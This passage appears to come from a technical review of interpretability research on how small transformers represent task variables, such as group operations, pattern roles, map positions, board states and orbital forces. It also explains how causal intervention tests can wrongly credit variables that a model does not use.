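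A different 16-dimensional part carried the symbols that were ruled out, and neither part worked in place of the other. Edits to this second part succeeded only about 75% of the time when the data included identity questions, and nearly 100% without them. Almost all the failures involved the identity, further evidence that the network solves those questions in another way.

These results show that the output depends on the two sets separately, but they provide less evidence about how the network computes them. The researchers trained W to produce the predicted answers, and the edits come after the last attention layer. With 16 dimensions for 16 symbols, each part might be a list of scores to raise or lower, close to the final output. Two other heads in the last layer provide evidence about the earlier computation. One mostly attends to the answers of facts that share the question's left symbol,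 and the other to those that share its right symbol. Both lower the scores of the symbols they attend to.

### Unseen groups and other structures

Training included two of the five groups with eight elements. The network was nearly as accurate on the other three as on the groups it had trained on, even when copying was impossible, so it had learned more than the tables of particular groups.

Todd and colleagues also tested structures that obey only some of the rules for groups. In a quasigroup, each element occurs once in every row and column of the table, so cancellation works, but the operation may not be associative. The network's accuracy on quasigroups never rose much above 50%, but it reached 100% with about 50 facts on questions that cancellation alone could solve. In a magma, where the only rule is that results stay within the set, accuracy was close to zero. One would expect these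 results from a network that relies on cancellation.

The network's success on a semigroup is harder to explain. A semigroup is associative, but it may lack an identity, and cancellation may fail. The network was still almost always right when given enough facts, even though associativity was its weakest strategy. The semigroup tested may have had other regularities that the network could use.

The strategies appeared in a similar order across training runs. The network first learned which symbols belong together, then how to copy facts, then identity and cancellation at about the same time, and finally some associativity. Networks trained on sequences that mixed more groups tended to generalise sooner and better, perhaps because copying solved fewer of their questions.

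### The role of a token in a pattern

Another kind of variable is the role a token plays in a pattern. The third token repeats the first in "p k p" (pattern ABA) and the second in "p k k" (pattern ABB). Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers to infer the pattern from one example and complete another in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* After "p k p r m", the next token should be r, and after "p k k r m", it should be m. They chose new tokens for every sequence and used a 12-layer network.

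The third token reveals the pattern only through its relation to the first two. A symbol abstraction head is an attention head that uses relations between tokens to turn a token into a representation of its role, here A or B. Li and Webb found three candidate heads in an early layer. At the third token, each head attended to whichever earlier token matched the third.

To separate role from token, they used pairs of examples with the same third token:

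| Example | Pattern | Third token | Role of third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| k p k | ABA | k | A |
| p k k | ABB | k | B |

They copied a head's output at the third token from one example to the other. That token is k in both examples, so it can't explain a change in the answer. Copying the three heads' outputs moved the prediction towards the answer for the other pattern. These outputs were also similar across examples with the same pattern, whatever the tokens were.

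However, the first token always has role A and the second always has role B. The heads might therefore encode the position of the matching token instead of an abstract role, and these edits can't distinguish the two. A pattern in which the same role could first appear at different positions would be a better test.

The network then has to apply the pattern to the new pair. Li and Webb trained probes on one pattern and tested them on the other. The probes detected which query token had which role in the first five layers, and which token was the correct answer from the eighth layer on. Li and Webb describe the change as a rotation that moves the correct token into the part of the activation used for the output, but the evidence for this step comes from decoding, not edits. Pretrained language models seem to use additional specialised heads at this stage that did not appear in these networks.

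### Which data lead to a shared role representation

To compare networks, Li and Webb needed a test that didn't depend on finding particular heads. For each layer, they calculated the average activation of the third token in ABA examples, e_A, and in ABB examples, e_B. They used the same tokens in both sets, so that the difference between the averages would reflect only the pattern. To change A into B on a new example, they replaced the activation z at every layer with

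z − e_A + e_B

The flip rate is how often the edit makes the network give exactly the answer for the other pattern. An edit that only made the network choose at random between the two query tokens would flip about half the answers, so a rate near 100% is strong evidence that one direction encodes the pattern for many different tokens.

The flip rate rose with the variety of the training data. It was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, increasing the number of patterns from two to ten raised the rate from 5% to 95%. These figures come from the point in training when each network first reached 95% accuracy, so the low rates aren't due to a failure to learn the task.

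A small vocabulary may make memorisation practical. With 100 tokens, there are only 100 × 99 × 2 = 19,800 possible examples of the two patterns. The training set had 2 million sequences, so each example would appear about 100 times. A network could learn the pattern of each example separately and still do well on test sequences, because these would be new combinations of familiar examples and queries. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million possible examples, and most would never appear in training.

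Networks with small vocabularies developed high flip rates after much longer training. A much smaller network with two layers took longer to become accurate, but it had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it did, even with 50 tokens. This fits the explanation that the larger network first used a shortcut that the smaller one lacked the capacity to learn.

Li and Webb also trained networks in which some tokens always had role A and others always had role B. Such a network can rely on which token it sees and ignore the pattern. As the share of these tokens rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero. Li and Webb then reversed the tokens' roles in the test data. Networks with a 100-token vocabulary failed this test if every token had had a fixed role in training, but networks with larger vocabularies passed it.

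The results for small vocabularies are not fully consistent. This experiment's training curves are for a vocabulary of 100, a size at which the other experiment found a flip rate of only 5% with no fixed roles. Differences in when the researchers measured the networks, or in the amount of data, might explain the discrepancy.

### Networks without attention

Li and Webb also changed the architecture, using a vocabulary of 10,000. The flip rate stayed at 100% when each position had its own MLP weights, and when attention used the same weights for three normally separate functions. It was about 90% when a small learned network replaced the usual comparison between tokens.

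A plain MLP, which has no attention heads, reached a 100% flip rate in all five runs, so a symbol abstraction head can't be necessary for a high flip rate. The MLP needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. The edit is also less specific in the MLP, which has no separate activation for the third token, so the researchers had to change the whole hidden vector. The result shows that the pattern can be changed independently of the tokens, but it doesn't show where or how the network computes the pattern.

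Li and Webb conclude that whether these representations emerge depends more on how varied the data are than on the architecture. The evidence supports this for short sequences of fixed length, which suit an MLP because every token has a fixed position. It is less clear whether the conclusion holds for tasks where the relevant tokens can appear anywhere.

They found similar effects in a task that pairs entities with attributes. The training data used arbitrary tokens, but an equivalent in words would be "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", which should be followed by "tall". The hypothesis is that the network gives both members of a pair the same label, then uses the queried entity's label to find its attribute. When the researchers changed the label at the query using vectors calculated from other entities, both a transformer and an MLP gave the other attribute 100% of the time. In the transformer,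 the rate fell to 44% when each token was always an entity or always an attribute in training, and to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens. As with A and B, the label might simply be the pair's position in the sequence, since the researchers calculated separate vectors for the first and second pairs.

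## Accurate prediction without the expected variable

In most of the experiments so far, researchers looked for a particular variable and found at least some version of it. But a network can predict well without the variable its task suggests. It may lack the variable and rely on regularities that are usually enough. It may have a partial version that works on common inputs and fails on others. Or it may use a different variable that works just as well for prediction.

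### Same state, same future

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a simplified Connect Four to show that a model can predict legal moves at a high rate without any information about the board. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and four in a row has no effect. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 makes a legal prediction in more than 99% of all possible states, because columns are rarely full.

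The researchers prove that a model has recovered the rules if its next-token predictions are exactly right after every possible sequence. Predictions that are nearly always right don't guarantee that the model has nearly recovered them. Two different states may allow the same next move and differ only several moves later, so the researchers test longer continuations in two ways:

- **Compression.** Two sequences that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations.
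- **Distinction.** Two sequences that lead to different states should allow different continuations, in the way the rules require.

For a small example, take a grid with two columns that hold three discs each:

| Moves so far | Discs in columns 1 and 2 | Legal next moves | Can "1, 1" come next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 or 2 | Yes |
| 2, 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 or 2 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 and 0 | 1 or 2 | No |

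A test of the next move can't distinguish these sequences, because both columns are still open in every row. A model that always allows both columns passes the compression test, since it treats all sequences alike, but it fails the distinction test by allowing "1, 1" after the third sequence. A model that had memorised individual games might fail the compression test by allowing "1, 1" after "1, 2" but not after "2, 1".

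Distinction has two scores, recall and precision. Six continuations are legal on the first board but become illegal on the last one only at their final move ("1, 1", "1, 2, 1", "2, 1, 1" and three longer ones). Recall is the share of these that the model also allows on one board and not on the other, so a model that distinguished the boards only by "1, 1" would score one-sixth. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct. Trained networks give every token some probability, so the researchers count a continuation as allowed if each of its tokens has a probability above 1%.

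### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes. The pickup and drop-off points came from real taxi records, but a program generated the routes on a map of 4,580 intersections. Each sequence contains the origin and destination, followed by a list of compass directions. The abstract task variable is the current intersection, which does not appear in the directions. The state consists of this intersection and the destination.

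The researchers trained networks on three kinds of route: shortest routes, routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection read by linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
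| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect. The first network also found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination.

Probes can decode the current intersection from all three networks, so none of them lacks the variable entirely. But the compression scores show that the networks' predictions also depend on the route the taxi took to get there. This fits the diagnosis of a partial variable, particularly for the random-walk network, which separates different states almost perfectly but often makes different predictions for the same state when it is reached by different routes.

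The compression test is strict, however. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted a single disagreement as failure. Suppose a network's predictions after two routes to the same place differ at one step in 1,000, and each continuation has 40 steps. The 30 continuations would contain 1,200 steps, and about 70% of pairs would fail. When the researchers compared only the next step, the random-walk network scored 100%. Its score of 50% on full continuations is therefore compatible with treating routes to the same intersection alike nearly all the time.

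The test routes were also random walks, which the networks trained on shortest routes had rarely if ever encountered. The test included only routes in which the network gave every step a probability above 1%, but some of the poor scores may still be due to unfamiliar input.

### False streets and detours

To visualise what the networks had learned, the researchers tried to reconstruct a street map from the routes each network generated. Their algorithm added a false street only when real streets could not account for a route. The map for the random-walk network still contained many impossible streets, including some labelled "northwest" that left an intersection to the east.

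A few random errors might have produced such a map even if the network had an accurate one. As a control, the researchers randomly changed directions in correct routes to match the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors are unlikely to be random errors made with an accurate map.

Detours greatly reduced the share of valid trips from the networks trained on shortest routes. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's turn with the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability, while keeping the destination reachable. The shortest-route network's trips were valid 99% of the time without detours, 66% with detours at 1% of steps, and 6% with detours at 10% of steps. At least 93% of the random-walk network's trips were valid, even with detours at up to half of steps.

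The shortest-route network probably doesn't have an accurate map that it can use everywhere, because such a map would have let it recover from wrong turns. But its training routes never contained a wrong turn, so it didn't have to learn to recover from one. The random-walk network was trained on travel from anywhere to anywhere, and it handled wrong turns well despite its false streets and middling compression score. A partial variable may be enough for a task if training covers the situations that the task involves.

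### Random games and championship games

The same tests separate two versions of OthelloGPT that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games:

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

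Here a detour replaces the network's move with a randomly chosen legal one. Without detours, both networks produced only legal games.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network trained on random games recovered the rules and the other network did not. Their claim about the random-game network is slightly too strong, because Cao and colleagues found that its probability of playing an illegal move rises over the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

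The contrast has more than one possible cause. Random games cover unusual positions that strong players avoid, but the championship dataset was also much smaller. A perfect predictor of championship moves might also fail the compression test, because two players can reach the same board by different openings, and the openings may reveal something about how each of them plays. The best prediction could then differ even though the board is the same. In random games, earlier moves carry no such information. This objection applies only to the compression score, since illegal moves after a detour are errors regardless of who is playing.

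### Testing what a network generalises by

Compression and distinction concern the task a network was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask instead which variable guides a network when it learns something new. Their method, the inductive-bias probe, works as follows:

1. Specify the states that the network is supposed to represent.
2. Create a small new task by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1.
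3. Fine-tune a copy of the network (that is, train it further) on 100 labelled sequences.
4. Record the copy's answers for sequences it was not fine-tuned on.
5. Repeat this with 100 different tasks.

If the network generalises by state, two sequences that lead to the same state should get the same answer in every task. Two sequences that lead to different states should often get different answers. In symbols, if m(x) is a fine-tuned copy's answer for the sequence x, the two scores are

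R = P( m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to the same state )

D = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to different states )

where the probabilities are taken over all tasks and pairs of sequences. The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

One of their systems is a walker on a line with five positions. It starts at position 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. If the network is fine-tuned to answer 1 after the first sequence and it generalises by position, it should also answer 1 after the second.

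The transformer predicted only legal moves on this line, but it scored 0.48 on R and 0.68 on D. An LSTM, a network that passes a running state from one token to the next, scored 0.78 on R and 0.92 on D. On Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored about the same on R as one with random initial weights (0.70 against 0.71) and worse on D (0.62 against 0.84). Training on Othello games apparently had not led the transformer to rely on the board when learning other tasks.

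### Grouping states by legal moves

Vafa and colleagues then tested a different variable, the set of legal next moves. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line all allow the same three tokens, and only the ends differ, because the walker can't leave the line. A network that generalised by legal moves would tend to confuse the three middle positions with each other but not with the ends.

All the networks, on the line and in Othello, were more likely to give two different states the same answer if the states allowed the same moves. A network fine-tuned to reproduce the whole Othello board often got some squares wrong but left the set of legal moves unchanged.

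Next-token prediction makes such a grouping useful. At each step, the network only has to output the legal moves, and a transformer can attend to all the earlier tokens, so it doesn't need to pass an exact position forward. The one-layer bracket network from the earlier experiments likewise recomputed its counts at every token. The LSTM can access earlier tokens only through its running state, which may be why it kept the positions more distinct.

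These findings are compatible with the successful edits to OthelloGPT's board representation, which test how the network predicts the next move. The inductive-bias probe measures whether the network's new answers depend on the board after fine-tuning on a few examples. A network could compute the board in its middle layers and convert it into a set of legal moves by its final layers. Fine-tuning might then rely on the legal moves because they are easier to use.

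The Othello test also covers only a small part of the game. The researchers used 210 openings, each a different ordering of the same ten moves, so that a network couldn't score well just by recognising that two sequences contain the same moves. None of these openings reached the middle of the game.

### Planets without gravity

The best-known result from the 2025 study concerns planetary orbits. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a gravitational force. The force between a star and a planet of masses m₁ and m₂, at distance r, is

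F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999.

The expected variable is the Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In the inductive-bias probe, networks fine-tuned on simple functions of this state made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The researchers also fine-tuned the network on the true force values for 1% of the observations of our solar system's planets, and it predicted the rest poorly.

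They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used symbolic regression to summarise its predictions. This method searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They applied it separately to five random samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies:

| Sample | Formula fitted to the network's forces (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
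| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The same method recovered Newton's law in every sample from a comparison model that received the true state, so it can find the law when the predictions follow it.

Symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, including inaccurate predictions that follow no simple rule. The five strange formulas show that the forces the network predicted didn't obey Newton's law, but they are weak evidence that the network applied a different law in each sample.

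A network also can't infer a light planet's mass from its positions, because that mass has almost no effect on the orbit. The fine-tuning data therefore included two true force values from every test system, which left distance as the main thing that varied. In another experiment, with two bodies of similar mass, the fitted formula was still wrong (m₁ / eʳ).

The network clearly didn't use force as a variable to generalise. It may have had no compact description of an orbit, or it may have had one that wasn't based on force.

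### Force or ellipse

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the outcome depends on how the researchers presented the data and built the network. The paper first examines the original network's input vectors. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, each starting with its own random vector, so neighbouring positions were initially as unrelated as distant ones. After training, the best linear map from these vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. The network represented a circular orbit as a blurred cloud, which makes distances hard to compute.

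In smaller experiments on one-dimensional waves, they measured how this problem depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Halving the number of bins removes about 60% of the error. Using coordinates without bins avoids the problem, but small errors then accumulate as the network predicts from its own predictions. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the network much more robust to these accumulating errors. With the best noise level, networks without bins predicted orbits more accurately than networks with bins, at every amount of data tested.

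Even these networks did not have an accurate representation of force until the researchers also limited how far back they could attend. Linear probes for force and for the shape of the ellipse gave opposite results at the two extremes:

| Positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Last 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

With 100 past positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue along it. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they give the planet's approximate location and speed, which a network can use to calculate the force and then the next position.

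The networks with longer contexts made better predictions, although they represented force less accurately. Liu and colleagues suggest that they predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. This result supports the third diagnosis, that the network uses a different variable that works at least as well for prediction. The star's mass is fixed in these data, so an ellipse, a position on it and a direction of travel determine the planet's velocity and the force on it. Only the form of the information differs, and this affects which new tasks are easy to learn.

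The evidence for the force representation has a weakness. If Δt is the time between observations, the planet's acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

A network with a two-position context has to use both positions to predict the next one. If an activation contains all three positions, a linear probe can estimate the acceleration by adding and subtracting them, even if the network never used force to make its prediction. This formula is only approximate here because the intervals are long. It gives the horizontal and vertical components of the force but not its overall strength, which no linear combination of positions provides, so the probe's success on overall strength is more informative than its success on the components. Liu and colleagues used only probes and did not test whether editing the decoded force changes the predicted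 position.

Their experiment also doesn't show what the original network had learned. They found representations of ellipses in networks trained on a simpler dataset, with one planet, a star that never moved and a single time interval, but did not run the inductive-bias probe on those networks. They showed that the original network had a poor map of positions, which could explain why it failed to learn force, but not that it represented ellipses instead.

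### Physical hints during training

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and the long context but changed the training. They trained one version of the model to predict each planet's angular momentum as well as the next token. Angular momentum depends on mass, position and velocity, and stays constant along an orbit. They used the extra output only in training and generated orbits by ordinary next-token prediction.

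Averaged over five training runs, the squared error of the generated positions fell from 0.86 to 0.14 squared astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from Earth to the Sun). The version with angular momentum had the lower error in all five matched pairs. A control that predicted a quantity that isn't conserved had a much higher average error, 2.02, but it beat the angular-momentum version in two of the five pairs. The benefit is probably real, but the large variation between runs makes it hard to say how much of it comes from conservation.

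Another version represented positions relative to the star and learned how a planet's activation should change between observations. This extra objective used no information about force or mass. Christou and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on 25 force labels per orbit and compared the predicted force directions with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. This version averaged 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain network, and it still scored higher when the researchers made the orbits more elongated or doubled the star's mass.

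The average would be 0.54 if every arrow were about 57 degrees off, so this is a better basis for learning force but still a poor one. The main force comparison also used only one pretraining run of each network.

Every true orbit conserves angular momentum, but networks that predicted positions more accurately did not reliably conserve it better. An extra component that compared pairs of bodies reduced the relative-position network's position error from 0.20 to 0.06 but increased its angular momentum drift from 0.45 to 0.61.

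### Applying a function without representing it as a whole

A missing variable need not lead to poor generalisation. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a small transformer that learns invented functions from examples in its input. Its encoder reads the examples and the question, and its decoder writes the answer. An input might contain these definitions:

A = red, B = blue, D = pink

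B S D = pink blue pink

In one example, the question is "A S B", where A is red, B is blue, and S is a function that outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again. The answer is therefore "blue red blue". The functions and colours change from one input to the next. On 2,000 new combinations of definitions, the network was 94% accurate.

One would expect it to infer what S does, store this as a single activation and apply it to A and B, much as other small transformers use task vectors. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the function from activations throughout the network, and none did better than chance. They traced the answer to a group of attention heads that instead do the following:

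1. Trace each colour in the example back to its place on the left-hand side. Pink comes from D in third place, and blue from B in first place, so the output pattern is third, first, third.
2. Attach colours to the same places in the question. A is in first place and red, and B is in third place and blue.
3. Output the colours in the order of the pattern, which gives blue, red, blue.

The same steps work for any function that only rearranges or repeats its arguments. The network needs the source position of each output colour, but it doesn't have to combine these positions into one description of the function. A set of pointers, each attached to a different token, replaces the expected variable.

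To test this account, the researchers swapped the information about the places of A and B in the question and left the pattern from the example unchanged. The head that selects the output should then choose the wrong colour, and its attention did move from the right colour to the wrong one. Random shuffles of the position information did not have this effect. The swap also raised the scores of the predicted wrong colours, but accuracy fell only to 76%. Other heads do similar work, and the edit didn't change them. The causal evidence is therefore stronger for the head's attention than for the network's answers.

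The failure of the function probes is a little surprising. If a token's activation encodes that the first output colour came from the third place, a probe should be able to rule out many functions and guess the right one more often than chance. The negative result is good evidence against a simple function vector, but it doesn't show that the activations contain no information about the function.

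Tang and colleagues found a similar set of heads in a larger network, trained on functions with up to five arguments. But when they moved the function symbol in the original network's task to the front, changing "A S B" to "S A B", accuracy dropped to chance. The network can apply its rule to new symbols and new functions, but only if the function symbol comes second.

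## How causal tests can credit a variable the model does not use

An interchange intervention is a stronger test than a probe because it requires one particular change in the output. But an edit may produce that change through a pathway the network never uses on ordinary inputs. The test then seems to confirm a variable that the network does not use to make its predictions. Researchers can check for such errors by running the tests on networks for which they already know the right answer.

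### Arithmetic with an unused variable

Lepori and colleagues trained a transformer on two arithmetic tasks, and this model allows a check of this kind. Each input specifies a task and three numbers, a, b and c. The first task requires the remainders when a is divided by 29 and b is divided by 31. The second requires the same remainder for a, and the remainder when c is divided by 23.

An accurate network's answers to the first task can't depend on c, so a method that credits the remainder of c on that task is wrong. Nonlinear probes gave this wrong result, as described earlier. Lepori and colleagues ran four causal methods on the same network.

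Two of the methods, a version of distributed alignment search and the researchers' own circuit probing, correctly credited only the two remainders that each task needs. Circuit probing selects a small set of weights in one attention or MLP block so that the block's outputs cluster by the value of the variable. Removing the weights selected for the shared remainder destroyed accuracy on both tasks. Removing those for the remainder of b destroyed accuracy on the first task but left some accuracy on the second, and removing those for the remainder of c had the reverse pattern of effects.

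The third method, amnesic probing, erases everything a linear classifier could use to recover a variable. It did not reveal this division between the tasks. The fourth method used a probe to guide gradient edits, like those that succeeded on OthelloGPT's board. Here the edits provided no evidence that the network used any of the variables, including the ones it needed. The researchers conclude that the edits changed the probe's output without changing anything the network used. Causal tests can therefore also miss a variable that the network does use.

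Another experiment tested whether the methods could distinguish two algorithms that always give the same answer. The task was to compute a² − b² modulo 113, which can also be computed as (a + b) × (a − b). Circuit probing and ordinary probes found a² and −b² in the attention block but not a + b or a − b. Alignment search strongly supported this result, and amnesic probing weakly supported it.

These results are reassuring about interchange interventions, but they come from small networks and cover only a few variables. The tests can still fail when the activations are arranged less conveniently.

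### A swap that joins two unrelated units

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one such failure with a thought experiment about grammar. In English, the number of the subject determines the form of the verb, as in "the woman is" and "the women are". Suppose someone proposes that gender determines the form instead, so that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A competent language model doesn't follow this rule, so no test should confirm it.

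A small invented network shows how a causal test could credit a variable the model does not use. Its activation has two units. The first is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and later parts of the network do not use it. The second is −0.5 for singular subjects and +0.5 for plural ones, and the network outputs a plural verb when this unit is positive.

The base is "the man", with activation (−1, −0.5), and the source is "the woman", with activation (+1, −0.5). Copying the gender unit has no effect, because it isn't connected to the output. Copying the number unit has no effect either, because it has the same value in both activations.

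Now suppose that the alignment map is a rotation that assigns the variable to the diagonal direction, (1, 1). The swap then works as follows:

1. Subtract the base from the source, which gives (2, 0).
2. Keep only the part of this difference that lies along the diagonal, which is (1, 1).
3. Add it to the base, which gives (0, +0.5).

The number unit is now positive, so the verb becomes plural, as the false rule predicts. The inputs differed in the gender unit, but the output changed because of the number unit. With "the woman" as base and "the man" as source, the result is (0, −1.5) and the verb is singular, again as predicted. The false rule scores 100% on pairs of opposite gender.

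Swaps between singular subjects of the same gender leave the activation unchanged, so the verb stays singular. The rule requires a singular verb when both subjects are masculine, but a plural verb when both are feminine, as with "the woman" and "the queen", so the test fails on feminine pairs. With equal numbers of masculine and feminine subjects, including every ordered pair lowers the score to 75% and reveals that the toy model does not use the variable.

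This works only because the network's ordinary answers for feminine subjects contradict the rule. If the researchers count "no change" as the correct result for same-gender pairs, as Sutter and colleagues did, the swap passes on every pair. Any false hypothesis that agrees with the network's ordinary answers also passes on every pair, as long as swaps between inputs with the same value change nothing.

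### The subspace illusion and a reply

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described a closely related problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, the illusion combines two perpendicular directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, like the gender unit. The other, called dormant, affects the output but doesn't separate the inputs. The number unit differs from a dormant direction because plural subjects activate it.

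Makelov and colleagues argued that such an edit misrepresents the network because it relies on the null space, the part of the activation that later computation ignores. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that a genuine variable may also lie partly in the null space. For example, both units might be −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, while the output depends only on the second. The diagonal is then a natural direction for number, although the output ignores its component along the first unit. A swap along the diagonal changes the verb, and this effect is genuine.

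The objection is sound, but copying only the unit that the output depends on still distinguishes the two cases. In Wu's kind of case, that is the second unit, and copying it changes the verb because it differs between the base and the source. In the gender example, the copy changes nothing. This check is easy when the edit comes just before the final scoring step, which is linear, but harder when several nonlinear layers follow, since there may be no direction that they ignore completely.

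### Edits outside the normal range

The diagonal swap produced the activation (0, +0.5), but no real subject has a gender value of 0. Grant and colleagues (2025) use the term "divergent representations" for directions that are inactive in ordinary computation but become active under an edit. According to Sutter and colleagues, Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence, which stays within the null space, from pernicious divergence, which triggers computation that real inputs would not. The gender value of 0 is harmless because no later computation uses it.

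One might therefore reject any edit that produces unfamiliar activations. But with a more flexible map, some of the edits that support the false rule look entirely normal. When a linear alignment map assigns one coordinate to the variable, the swap has the form

edited activation = b + [r · (s − b)] w

where b and s are the base and source activations, r is the direction along which the map measures their difference, and w is the direction in which it changes the base. A rotation requires r and w to be the same. Other invertible linear maps allow them to differ, provided that r · w = 1.

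With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 0.5), "the woman" and "the man" differ by 2 along r. The swap therefore adds (2, 1) to the base and gives (+1, +0.5), which is exactly the activation for "the women". The verb becomes plural, as the false rule predicts, and a check for unusual activations would not flag this swap. The reverse swap subtracts (2, 1) from "the woman" and gives (−1, −1.5), which no real subject produces, so the check has to cover swaps in both directions.

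### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues define the general problem in terms of two directions:

- A **discriminative direction** separates the inputs by the value of the proposed variable. Activations lie above a threshold d along this direction for one value and below −d for the other.
- A **steering direction** controls the output. If an activation lies above a threshold t along this direction, the network gives the answer that the hypothesis assigns to the first value. Below −t, it gives the answer for the second.

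A parasite feature is a variable that an alignment map appears to find because the map uses one direction in activation space to move activations along another, even though the two directions are causally independent in the network. Makelov's illusions are a special case.

The paper doesn't define causal independence formally, but it gives two conditions, either of which should usually be enough: the directions concern unrelated features of the data, or moving along one has no effect on how the network uses the other. The first is easier to judge for synthetic data, because the rules show which variables are related. But a parasite may also connect two related variables that the network processes separately, and then the rules don't show whether the directions are causally independent.

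The researchers prove that an invertible linear map can produce a parasite feature whenever the two directions aren't parallel and

gap / spread > (max + t) / (2d)

Here *gap* is the smallest distance between any activation and a steering threshold. *Max* is the largest distance of any activation from zero along the steering direction. *Spread* is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between inputs with the same value.

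The condition is easiest to understand when the discriminative and steering directions are perpendicular. The map multiplies each difference along the discriminative direction by a factor λ and adds the result along the steering direction. Swaps between inputs with different values must cross the threshold from any starting point, so λ × 2d must exceed max + t. Swaps between inputs with the same value must not cross it, so λ × spread must be less than gap. A suitable λ exists if (max + t) × spread is less than 2d × gap.

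In the gender example, suppose the gender unit varies between 0.95 and 1.05 for feminine subjects and between −1.05 and −0.95 for masculine ones. Then d can be 0.9, and the spread is 0.1. All subjects are singular, so the number unit is always −0.5. With t = 0.1, the gap is 0.4 and the maximum is 0.5. The left side of the inequality is 4 and the right side is 0.33, so any λ between 0.33 and 4 works, including the λ = 0.5 used by the map in the previous example.

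A second theorem covers rotations, which can't amplify a difference. It requires that d exceed max + t and that the spreads along the two directions sum to less than twice the gap. The diagonal swap worked in the example because both conditions hold there.

The first theorem is slightly stronger than its proof supports. Under the theorem, the network agrees with the false algorithm on every pair of inputs. But when both inputs have the same value, the proof shows only that the output doesn't change, so it matches the algorithm only if it already did. The proof therefore doesn't cover a nonsensical rule about gender, but it does cover a plausible hypothesis that fits the network's ordinary answers, which is where a mistake would matter most.

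### Gender, verbs and sentiment

Sutter and colleagues checked whether real networks meet these conditions by testing the gender rule on Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model that handles both gender and number correctly. They trained alignment maps on 400 pairs of sentences with singular subjects and tested them on 50 others. One kind of map was a rotation, and the other, "rotation+linear", also stretched two of the rotated coordinates, which gives it only slightly more freedom.

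The rotation+linear maps strongly shifted the verb's number in line with the false rule. Rotations had a less consistent effect. The researchers repeated the test on two other models and measured the change in the ratio of the predicted verb form's probability to the original form's. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation+linear map increased this ratio about 17-fold, compared with about 8-fold for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map increased it about 12-fold. The rotations may have found parasite features there too, though the paper leaves this open.

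The size of the effect alone wouldn't have shown that the rule was false, so the researchers examined the plane that the map had stretched in Pythia's fourth layer. They moved test prompts to points across the plane and recorded how the verb changed. Ordinary prompts lay in a central region where the output didn't change, and gender separated them along one diagonal. The regions that produced singular and plural verbs lay at opposite ends of the other diagonal.

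For genuine number agreement, by contrast, prompts were already in the region that produces the correct verb form, singular for singular subjects and plural for plural ones. This check is useful because a variable that the network uses should have the right effect at the values that real inputs give it.

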